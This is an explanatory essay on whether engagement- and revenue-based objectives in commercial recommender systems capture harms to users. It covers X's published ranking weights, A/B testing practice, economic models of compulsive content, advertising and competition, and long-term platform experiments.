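# Do commercial objectives capture the risks that recommender systems pose to their users?

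## How commercial recommenders are tuned, and what can go wrong for users

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, products or advertisements, for a particular user. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, choose the films on Netflix's home screen and suggest further purchases on Amazon. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) collects companies' own figures on their use. Netflix attributed 75% of viewing to some form of recommendation, and YouTube attributed 60% of clicks on its home screen to recommendations.

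Engineers tune every recommender to raise some quantity, called its objective. Companies mostly choose revenue or some measure of engagement, which is user activity they can record, such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Neither is the same as user welfare, which is how well off people are by their own considered judgement. These objectives often rise with welfare, since people return to a service they find useful, but they can also rise when welfare does not. For example, someone may watch videos until two in the morning and wish the next day that they had gone to bed, while the company records the extra viewing as higher engagement. People disagree about how often this happens and whether a company would notice it from its own metrics.

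### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

X, which went by the name Twitter until July 2023, has published more of its ranking code than other large social networks, so it makes a convenient worked example. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a single post through the company's 2025 code. When a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests turn up the rest. Filters drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model predicts the probability that this particular user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying or reposting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. The documentation that X (2026)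 published in May writes the step as

Final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Smaller corrections follow. For instance, the default settings of the 2025 code multiply the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75. Other modules then insert advertisements.

The model learns the probabilities from records of past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. Twitter adjusted its weights with its platform metrics in mind, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online explainer. Most large platforms use this kind of engagement-prediction system, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023. Twitter became the first of them to publish its formula that year.

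That formula had ten terms. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights, and Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* defines the action each weight applies to. The table applies the weights to two invented posts, a gardener's tip on repotting orchids and a post mocking supporters of a rival political party. The probabilities are also invented.

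| Predicted action by the viewer | Weight (2023) | Orchid tip | Jibe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 5% |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Open the author's profile, then like or reply | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the conversation, then like or reply | 11 | 1% | 4% |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | 1% | 4% |
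| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for less of this, block or mute | −74 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Report | −369 | 0 | 0.02% |
| **Score** | | **0.48** | **1.48** |

The jibe scores three times as high, although the viewer is less likely to like it and ten times as likely to mute the author or ask to see less like it. Nearly all of the jibe's lead comes from the terms for replies and conversation. The two posts would tie if the jibe's chance of negative feedback rose from 1% to about 2.4%.

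These weights are now out of date. Bekavac and Mayer found that the September 2025 update left all 30 weights at a default of 0.0, and the documentation for the rewritten code that X released in January 2026 still had no values in May. X published working values on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists them for the Russian site SecurityLab: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. Opening the author's profile no longer counts, according to the table in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

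The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so its weight has to be large to have any effect. Readers quickly misread the weights as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a note the next day to correct them.

Under the August weights, the two invented posts change places. If only likes, reposts, replies, "not interested" and reports are counted, the orchid tip scores 0.07 and the jibe −0.20. But the released code also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people whom the viewer follows and who follow back. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the repository, describes this bonus in detail. If both authors qualify, the jibe leads again, by 0.55 to 0.22. The full formula has about sixty terms, so these totals are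 only a rough illustration. Still, the viewer's predicted behaviour is the same in all three calculations, and only the company's choice of weights changes the posts' order. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes, a limit that Bekavac and Mayer stress.

### How a company decides to ship a change

When an engineer proposes a change, such as a higher weight on replies, the company normally runs an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of the product and compares the results. Before the test starts, the team chooses a target metric that the change should raise, perhaps time spent per day. It also chooses guardrail metrics, such as app crashes, advertising revenue, or the number of posts that users report, which must not worsen by more than a set margin. If the target metric rises and the guardrail metrics stay within their margins, the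 company releases the change to everyone. Harm to users can therefore stop a launch by lowering the target metric or by worsening a guardrail metric too much, but a guardrail works only if someone has thought to measure that harm.

Whether guardrails protect users depends on which ones a company chooses. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, found that Twitter fed its experiment platform, Duck Duck Goose, statistics on Elon Musk's own experience of the site and on how lists of prominent Democratic and Republican accounts fared. Messing pointed out that treating partisan balance as equal in importance to the frequency of rule violations could keep Twitter from launching some safety features, because conservative accounts tended to share more misinformation.

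The target metric depends on how the company earns money. Jannach and Jugovac reviewed published field tests and found that news sites counted clicks, marketplaces counted bids and purchases, and ad-funded services tried to lengthen visits. Subscription services often use engagement as a measurable stand-in for retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Some shops want the recommender to steer buyers towards more profitable items.

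These metrics can mislead even as measures of business value. A better recommender at Google News drew about 30% more clicks among relatively active readers, but those clicks came from other parts of the page, so total clicks on the site did not rise. At eBay, a new ranking method raised clicks by only 3% but revenue by 6%. A shop may also credit its recommender with sales that would have happened anyway. Clicks are therefore an uncertain guide to a company's profit and a weaker guide to the customer's interest, which they reflect less directly.

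A two-week test will also miss an effect that builds over months, unless the company keeps a long-term holdout, a random group of users who go without the change for much longer. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, note that the choices of people in the treatment group still affect people in the control group. If a new ranking makes users in the treatment group more quarrelsome, users in the control group will meet them in the replies, and the measured difference between the groups will understate the harm. Outside researchers can seldom check for these problems, because platforms restrict access to the results of their internal experiments.

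### The harms, and three tests of an objective

The evidence on harm to users concerns four problems. People regret time they spend on a service, and they see content that distresses them or is hostile to them. They also lose money to fraud that a recommender showed them, as an ordinary post or a paid advertisement, and buy things that are worse or more expensive than what they would have found under a neutral ordering. Academic work has largely studied other outcomes. Pappalardo and colleagues reviewed 144 articles and identified nine types of outcome, such as polarisation, filter bubbles and the concentration of sales on a few products, but none of the nine is user welfare as such.

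Three tests help to decide whether an objective captures a given harm. The first is whether any term in the objective changes when the harm occurs. The second is whether that change makes the overall score worse. The third is whether the change in score reflects the full harm to the user or only the part that also hurts the company.

Time that users later regret spending on a post can raise its score, when it should lower it. Twitter's 2023 formula had no term for how long a viewer lingers on a post. Narayanan welcomed the omission, because ranking by involuntary attention favours material that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share. The August 2026 weights do include such a term, which adds 0.004 for each predicted second, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. By these weights alone, 13 seconds of predicted viewing add about as much to a post's score as a 10% chance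 of a like, and the formula subtracts nothing if the viewer later regrets the time.

The formula accounts for hostile content better, because it lowers the score when a viewer mutes, blocks or reports, although an angry reply raises it. The third test is harder to pass because X set the size of its negative weights partly by how rarely people take each action, so the −234 for a report is not an estimate of the harm to the person who saw the post.

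With fraud, the problem starts at the first test, because the published lists of predictions contain no term for the chance that the viewer will lose money. Victims who haven't yet recognized a scam have no reason to report it, and a click on its link even adds slightly to the post's score, at a weight of 0.2. X deals with fraud mainly outside the objective, through filters that keep posts labelled as spam or malicious from being recommended to people who don't follow the author, though followers may still see some of them. In a shop that tunes for revenue or margin, an expensive purchase counts as a success. The more profitable item may be the better one, but that can't be determined from revenue alone.

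### Do the losses come back to the company?

Defenders of commercial objectives can accept most of this about a single ranking formula and still argue that commercial objectives capture the risks to users, because a company depends on its results over years and harmed users leave. Twitter's engineers made a positive version of this argument in a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. They reported that people were more satisfied when the best tweets came first, according to both metrics and user surveys, and were more likely to return. Netflix credits recommendation and personalisation with cutting cancellations by several percentage points over the years, and values the effect at more than $1 billion a year. That gives it a strong financial reason to care whether subscribers feel they have wasted their time.

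Advertisers object too, and X's feed software takes their concerns into account by sorting posts by whether they are safe for brands and rearranging the feed so that ads appear beside compatible posts. Courts and regulators also put pressure on companies, a third source of pressure. DiResta and Kramer (2026) recall in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta had maintained for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, yet it agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost every US state.

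The argument that commercial objectives don't capture these risks is that each of these channels misses some harms. Users will leave over a harm only if they notice it, blame the service for it and have somewhere else to go, which is hard when their friends or customers all use the same service. In some formal models, engagement also rises while users' welfare falls. Even when dissatisfied users leave, the company may not learn why. Netflix loses so few subscribers that its researchers find it difficult to tie differences in cancellations to any one change in the algorithm. Advertisers pay to keep their brands away from hostile posts, but a company can satisfy them by moving the advertisements while still showing users the posts.

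Legal penalties come late and are often for something other than a recommender's harm to users. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million over the design of its paid checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not for how it ranked content. The Meta episode shows that legal pressure can change a product, but also that the company's ordinary objectives had not produced the same changes over the preceding years. A company's risk register, the list of threats it keeps under review, has a similar limit if it records harm to users only once that harm threatens the firm.

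Both sides can accept that some harm to users also costs the company money, but they disagree about how much of it does and how soon. If a scam costs its victim $500 and the platform $20 in lost future business, an objective that fully counts the $20 still misses 96% of the loss, and a two-week test may miss the $20 as well.

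## Theory: when engagement and profit part from user benefit

A company can fail to prevent harm to its users in two ways. It may want to please them but misread their behaviour, for example by assuming that a longer visit is a better one. Or it may know about the harm but lose too little money from it to change course, as when a platform loses $20 from a scam that costs the victim $500. Better measurement can correct a misreading, but a company that already knows about a harm needs a reason to act on it. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of both failures. These models can't establish how common either failure is, but they help researchers work out what must be true for engagement or profit to rise while users lose.

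### A well-meaning company that misreads its users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, and refills it. The host sees only how many chips the guest ate, and cannot tell whether the guest loved them or was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

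The user in their model has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self looks ahead. The reflective self's judgement is the measure of the user's welfare. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time, and four quantities determine how the visit turns out:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
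- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- **p** is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this property "moreishness".

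A visit has two phases. During the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. Then the user has had enough but carries on until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives

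Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It foresees how visits tend to go and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average. The table shows what happens as the company selects increasingly compulsive content, raising p while everything else stays fixed.

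| p | Average session (items) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Between the first row and the fourth, session length nearly doubles and the user loses nine-tenths of the benefit. Sessions are longest exactly when a visit is worth nothing. At the next step, the user quits "cold turkey", which puzzles the company because engagement rose in every previous test.

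Better content also lengthens sessions. If the company leaves p at 0 and raises q from 0.9 to about 0.95, sessions also grow to 19 items, but the user's utility rises to 19 instead of falling to 1. Finer records of session length wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because p and q affect it in exactly the same way. For example, if v = 6, a session with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 is worth 49 to the user, but with the two probabilities swapped it is worth 1. The distribution of session lengths is the same either way, with an average of 11 items. Real platforms record much more than session length, and some of those records, such as likes and comments, may help to separate the two cases. But a company needs some theory of what a like means before it can use likes to do this.

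Compulsive content isn't always bad for users in this model. More compulsive videos may also be more enjoyable. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, utility climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 at p = 0.68, where visits average 12 items. A company that kept raising p until sessions stopped growing would reach p = 0.95, with visits of almost 30 items that are again worth nothing to users.

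Engagement can also be a misleading measure of user benefit when users don't lose self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either be more compulsive than the best content or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. For example, a site may offer a long series of instructional videos when a short one would do. With p = 0 and W = 1, ten videos worth 2 each give the user a net benefit of 10, while two worth 7 each give 12, so a site that maximises session length would choose the series that benefits the user less.

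According to the same paper, engagement is a good guide when no available content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly the same value per item. For instance, if p never exceeds 0.05 and v stays within 0.05 of 2, users lose at most about 1.1 units of utility when a company maximises session length, out of roughly 10 if the best content would produce ten-item visits. Whether a real feed meets these conditions depends on what people post there, so the same objective could serve users well on one platform but not on another.

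A company can use a small survey to find out which situation it is in. Users in the model want 1/(1 − q) items, so the company can ask users how long they meant to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. At p = 0.9 in the table, users would report wanting ten items but consume 19. The company can also check whether people are happier after long sessions than after short ones. If p is greater than q, longer sessions leave users worse off beyond some length.

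These results define user benefit by the reflective self's judgment alone. Someone who thinks that the impulsive self's enjoyment also counts would see less harm in the extra nine items. The abrupt exit also assumes that users accurately predict how visits will go. People who underestimate p would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off, and the company wouldn't get even the late warning that their departure would provide. The model also leaves out habit, since what a user watched yesterday has no effect on what the user wants today. Exactly how interest fades matters less. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a version in which each item is worth a little less than the one before, and users behaved much as they did in the original.

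### What an incomplete objective leaves out

A company that adds survey answers to its objective still won't measure everything its users care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimising only part of what matters ends up making things worse. In their example, the designer of a recommender cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100 in the model. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the objective.

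In an invented example, the feed begins in chronological order, with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the optimiser shifts resources towards the measured attributes, the total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. After that, the objective keeps rising but the total falls. If no attribute can drop below zero, the process ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. A designer who had checked on users early would have found a real improvement and might have concluded that the objective was sound.

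Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. That need not be a disaster, because the lowest value may be tolerable. For utility to fall below any level one cares to name, two conditions must hold:

1. A large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible to reach or undesirable. In mathematical terms, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that provide at least that much is closed and bounded.
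2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

When both conditions hold, the outcome does not depend on which attributes the objective includes or how it is optimised, provided that the objective omits at least one attribute and the optimiser pursues the rest to the limit. When the first condition fails, an optimiser can pursue some incomplete objectives to the limit and still keep returning to states that are good for people. Diminishing returns are almost enough to meet the first condition. Roughly, each further unit of resource spent on an attribute must add less utility than the one before, and eventually almost none.

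This argument depends mostly on scarcity, which means that more of one attribute must eventually reduce another. A company with a badly designed feed may be able to improve revenue and well-being together for years before that trade-off begins, and it may stop or change course before it has done much damage.

One remedy in the paper is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the optimiser works on the rest. Guardrail metrics do this for harms that a company measures, but the designer in the paper's example left out well-being because it was hard to measure. Another remedy is to revise the objective repeatedly, each time including the attributes that matter most then. This guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the rate of revision. A company that reviews its objective once a year while its ranking models adapt every day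 may well fall outside the guarantee.

### Wavering users and committed ones

In both models so far, the company has good intentions. A company that seeks profit, by contrast, has reason to care about quality only as far as quality changes what people pay or do. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, Spence (1975) explained why such a company can choose the wrong level of quality even when customers know exactly what they are getting. The company bases its choice on its marginal customers, the ones on the verge of buying or leaving. Its other customers would buy anyway, and prices don't reflect how much they value quality.

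A hypothetical service has 90 committed users and 10 people who are wavering over whether to join. A change to its feed is worth $2 to each of the waverers, which is enough to persuade them to join. It makes each committed user $1 worse off, which isn't enough to make any of them leave. The company's user base grows from 90 to 100, but the new users gain $20 in total while the committed users lose $90, so users' total welfare falls by $70.

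A long-term holdout would not detect this loss, because retention would look just as good after a year. The company can also make the opposite error. If a change made the 90 better off by $1 each but drove out ten waverers who valued the service at $2 each, users would gain $70 overall, but the company would cancel the change because it lost ten users.

The example depends on committed users getting more value than it takes to keep them, and on the company being unable to profit from their satisfaction. If annoyed users scrolled less, advertising revenue would reflect part of the $90. But they may scroll more, as in the model with two selves, and then the misreading and the missing incentive reinforce each other. Suppose the users in the earlier table differ in what their time is worth. A person with W = 1.2 leaves once p passes about 0.87. At p = 0.9, a person with W = 1 has lost nine-tenths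 of the benefit but stays, and someone with W = 0.5 has lost 4.5 out of 15 and is far from leaving. The company learns something from the departure, but retention doesn't measure how much worse off the people who stayed have become.

### Harmful content and misleading advertisements

Advertising makes the problem worse, because a company that sells advertisements earns more when people stay longer, whether or not they are glad they did. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that such a company can profit from content that harms its users if the content is complementary to time spent, meaning that it makes users want to stay longer even though it makes the visit as a whole worse. For example, a quarrel in the replies might keep someone reading to see how it ends. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*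 (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues) makes this condition plausible, since hiding toxic posts in its field experiment reduced time spent and advertising impressions.

In the model by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the incentive disappears if the platform charges a subscription instead, because harmful content lowers the price people are willing to pay. This result assumes that users don't care how active other users are. When the researchers drop that assumption in an appendix, their findings about advertising still hold, but the one about subscriptions changes. This is perhaps because, if subscribers pay partly for a platform where others are active, content that keeps everyone active may raise the price it can charge, even if that content harms the people who read it.

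*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) locates the harm in the advertisements themselves. In the model, advertisements give people real information about whether a product suits them, but sometimes make an unsuitable product look good. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they don't realise how closely advertisers have targeted them.

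A numerical example shows why the money comes from naive users. A product suits half of all users. Its advertisement looks promising to 80% of the people whom the product suits and to 40% of those whom it doesn't. Sophisticated users who find the advertisement promising put the chance that the product suits them at 67%, and those who don't put it at 25%. Averaged over all sophisticated users, the estimate is 50%, the same as before they saw the advertisement. With the linear demand curves that Acemoglu and colleagues assume, total sales to these users therefore don't change. They buy more wisely, but the seller gains nothing from that and won't pay for it. Naive users believe that the advertisement looks promising to only 10% of the people whom the product doesn't suit. Their estimates are therefore 89% and 18%, which average 61% over all naive users. Sales to them rise, and the seller will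 pay the platform for the increase.

The platform therefore shows heavy advertising to naive users, who accept it because they expect to learn more from it than they do. The seller raises its price in response to the extra demand, so sophisticated users also pay more for the product, even if they avoid the platform. When the platform can offer several plans, it charges sophisticated users a subscription fee and shows heavy advertising to naive users. Both groups are worse off than if the platform earned its money from subscriptions alone.

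Most of this argument depends on the naive users' mistake. The best possible arrangement still includes some advertising for both naive and sophisticated users, because the information is useful. The seller's gain from sophisticated users is exactly zero because demand is linear, and it might be a small amount with other demand curves.

### Whether competition corrects the problem

Defenders of commercial objectives can reply that a company that treats its users badly will lose them to one that treats them better. Ichihashi and Kim (2022) argue in *Addictive Platforms* that whether this happens depends on how scarce attention is. In their model, each platform earns revenue from attention and chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but someone who has joined gets more out of each additional minute there. The consumer knows this before joining,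 can join several platforms and has limited attention to divide among them.

A rival has two opposite effects. It gives the consumer somewhere else to go, which discourages a platform from making its service too addictive. It also has attention that the platform can take, which encourages addictiveness. The balance between them shows up in the case that Ichihashi and Kim plot, where the benefit from a platform is 1 − e^−(a − d), with a for attention and d for addictiveness, and each unit of attention costs the consumer 0.5. Solving the model for two different limits on attention gives these results:

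| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness | Consumer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.69 | Two | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A consumer with 0.69 units of time would spend all of it on a service with no addictive features, so a monopolist gains nothing by adding them. Two rivals add them anyway, each to get a larger share of that time, and the consumer loses about 30% of the payoff. If the consumer has a full unit, a monopolist can get more of the consumer's time by making the service more addictive, and does so until the consumer is about to leave. Competition then helps the consumer, who can threaten to spend the time elsewhere.

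The case that applies to social media depends on where the extra minutes come from. If a more addictive feed takes time mainly from other apps, attention is scarce in the model's sense and competition tends to make things worse. If it takes time from sleep or work, competition is more likely to help. Ichihashi and Kim also consider platforms that must spend money to become more addictive. When the cost is high enough, competition harms the consumer however much attention there is, and the platforms themselves would earn more if they agreed on a common limit. The authors liken this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a pasture overgraze it.

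Competition harms users only if they use several platforms. If they could join only one, competition would drive addictiveness to zero. The harm also depends on platforms having to sacrifice quality to gain attention, because rivalry improves the service when the same features both please users and keep them there. In the version where addictive features cost nothing to add, the result also depends on the monopolist leaving them out when they would bring no extra attention. Even a small cost of adding them would give it a reason to leave them out.

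Ichihashi and Kim assume that the consumer understands what addictive services do, but in *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026), only some users do. An established platform competes with an entrant, and each decides how much harmful but engaging content to show. Rational users take the harm into account when they choose a platform, while naive users ignore it. At equal levels of harm, everyone prefers the established platform.

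The outcome depends on the share of rational users. Suppose, using invented figures, that the established platform earns $10 per user at the maximum level of harmful content. It earns $7 at the level where rational users would just prefer the platform to nothing, and $5 at the level where they would just prefer it to the entrant's cleanest feed. Suppose also that the platform's advantage is large enough for naive users to stay whatever it does. Without a competitor, the platform would moderate its content once rational users made up more than 30% of the total, because $7 from every user would then exceed $10 from the naive users alone. With a competitor, moderation is reliably more profitable only above 50%, because keeping rational users now means earning only $5 per user.

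Below 30%, competition changes nothing for users. The established platform shows naive users the maximum amount of harmful content. Rational users move to the entrant, which shows them just enough harmful content to cancel out the benefit of using it. Above 50%, competition helps, because the established platform has to offer everyone a better feed than a monopolist would. Between 30% and 50%, the established platform sometimes moderates and sometimes shows the maximum, and in part of that range users do worse than they would under a monopoly.

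Retention would be a poor guide to user benefit in this market, because the platform keeps all of its naive users while showing them the worst feed it can. Making it easier to leave can backfire. When rational users move to an entrant, the established platform has less reason to limit harmful content for those who remain, and the entrant can then show more harmful content too. Banchio and colleagues find similar results when people use both platforms, when they value each other's presence, or when they differ by degrees in how far they take harm into account. They also cite evidence that people may suffer from staying off a platform that others use, so leaving can be harmful too. Their result, however, requires harmful content to be at least as attractive to naive users as harmless content. If people quickly noticed that a feed was making them miserable, more users would be rational and competition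 would work better.

Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about advertising. Competition between platforms reduces users' losses, but naive users still overvalue advertisements, so a platform can attract them with a plan that is bad for them.

Competition can also benefit an app's users when a rival decides to treat its own users badly, which neither side of the argument would expect. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes an app whose rival switches to extremely addictive content. The rival's users stay longer each time but come back less often, so the rival becomes worse at attracting people. The paper proves that the first app may nevertheless respond by showing fewer advertisements, and may give up so much profit in doing so that people use it more than before.

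### Users with agents of their own

In most of these models, people have to compare platforms themselves. A software agent could do this for them by asking several platforms for recommendations and choosing one. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines when this would leave a user better off than staying with one platform. Each platform in the model offers an item with a true value to the user of between 0 and 1, and may describe the item as better than it is. The agent sees every description but learns the true value only of the item the user consumes.

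If the agent believes the platforms' descriptions, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum. The descriptions then contain no information, so the agent chooses at random and the user gets the average of the available platforms. That may well be worse than the platform the user started with.

Zheng and colleagues therefore have the agent record how far each platform's claims have exceeded the truth and subtract this excess from the platform's later claims. They prove that the user's average gain over the original platform is at least the benefit of accurate comparison minus two losses. The first is the loss while the agent learns, which grows with the number of platforms and shrinks with the number of items the user has consumed. The second depends on how much each platform's exaggeration varies. Steady exaggeration does no lasting damage, however large, because the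 agent learns to discount it.

Suppose that accurate comparison would add 0.3 to the value of the average item, and that varying exaggeration could subtract up to 0.1. If the agent fully updates its record of a platform each time and chooses with little randomness, the guarantee takes effect after about 50 items with ten platforms, and after about 100 with twenty. Before then, the user may do much worse than at the start. For example, suppose twenty platforms all claim the maximum, but the original is worth 0.5, another is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. The user averages at most 0.15 over the first ten choices, although a platform twice as good as the original was available throughout.

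Simulations gave mixed results. In an artificial market, the credibility records raised average utility above the original platform's by the end of the run. In a market that Zheng and colleagues based on Amazon data, the records helped correct overstated claims, but users still did worse on average than on the original platform.

The guarantee also requires the agent to learn exactly how much each item was worth to its user. An agent that inferred this from viewing time would make the same mistake as the well-meaning company. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss this problem for a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed on the user's behalf. The plug-in has no profit motive, but without better information about what the user values, it would still favour whatever kept the user watching.

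## Experiments that companies run on their own systems

Companies are well placed to check whether these models describe their own users, because they already test most changes before releasing them. But their tests are usually short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. Since the companies care about results over a quarter or a year, they have to extrapolate. A standard task is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a new ranking will affect the number of daily users in six months.

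Short tests can easily miss slow harms. According to the workshop's participants, a ranking change on a social network takes about a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect levels off exponentially, a two-week test will show little more than a quarter of it. A change that would eventually drive away 1% of daily users would then look like a loss of less than 0.3%, which could easily fall within a guardrail's margin.

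### Harms that longer tests caught

Google's search-advertising team suspected that people who saw poor ads gradually learned to ignore ads in general, a habit it called ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the team measured this habit separately from people's immediate reaction to the ads on the page. One group of browsers received a changed set of ads, usually for about three months, while a control group received the normal ones. Then both groups received identical ads. If the first group still clicked less often than the control group, the difference had to come from something its users had learned earlier.

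This design produced no result until the treatment was over, so the team added a second comparison. Each day it showed the changed ads to a new random set of browsers that had otherwise seen the normal ads, and compared this set with the browsers that had seen the changed ads all along. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) traced these shifts to the quality of the ads that people had previously seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages the ads led to.

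Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing the formula that ranks ads to count the long-term effect of showing each one. Over two years, it cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half. The objective now included a harm to users, but Google measured that harm by lost clicks, so the measure left out users who found the ads tiresome but kept clicking.

The online radio service Pandora found that a short test could badly underestimate the size of an effect even when it got the direction right. The experiment ran between June 2014 and June 2016, according to its registry entry, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* that Pandora divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and kept each at a fixed level of advertising for 21 months. The top group heard more than twice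 as many ads as the bottom one. Over the full period, listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have suggested.

Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) varied the number of ads for another seven million Pandora users over 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to settle, but the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months. A six-month test would therefore have measured the full effect on subscriptions but only part of the effect on listening. A listener who subscribes to escape the ads also brings the company money, even though the ads made the free service worse.

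A longer test sometimes reverses an early result. Facebook ran an experiment for more than a year in which it sent people only the notifications it judged relevant to them. According to Sigerson and colleagues, time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Instagram later sent far fewer notifications, choosing those most likely to change what the recipient did, and Meta (2022) reported no decline in engagement.

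Changes to content quality have produced similar reversals. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group. When Microsoft deliberately worsened Bing's search results, people put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often. In a Facebook test known partly from an internal document, weaker penalties for clickbait raised activity after a month but lowered it after two years.

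These cases are good evidence for the defenders of commercial objectives, since treating users better eventually benefited the business. But the benefit can take a long time to appear, and a team that judged YouTube's change on watch time after three weeks would have dropped it.

A company can also respond by changing the metric. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). The change reduced the reward for misleading thumbnails, but compulsive viewing also raises watch time.

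### Ads in the Facebook feed

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the main feed for a random 0.5% of its users, a much longer test than Pandora's. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) reports that users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than this group.

The researchers also tried to measure welfare directly. In March and April 2022 they offered 53,083 users in 13 countries a random sum between $5 and $100 to stay off Facebook for a month. Respondents knew that some who accepted would later receive the offer for real, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The sum that half of the users would refuse was $31.95 a month in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference well within chance variation.

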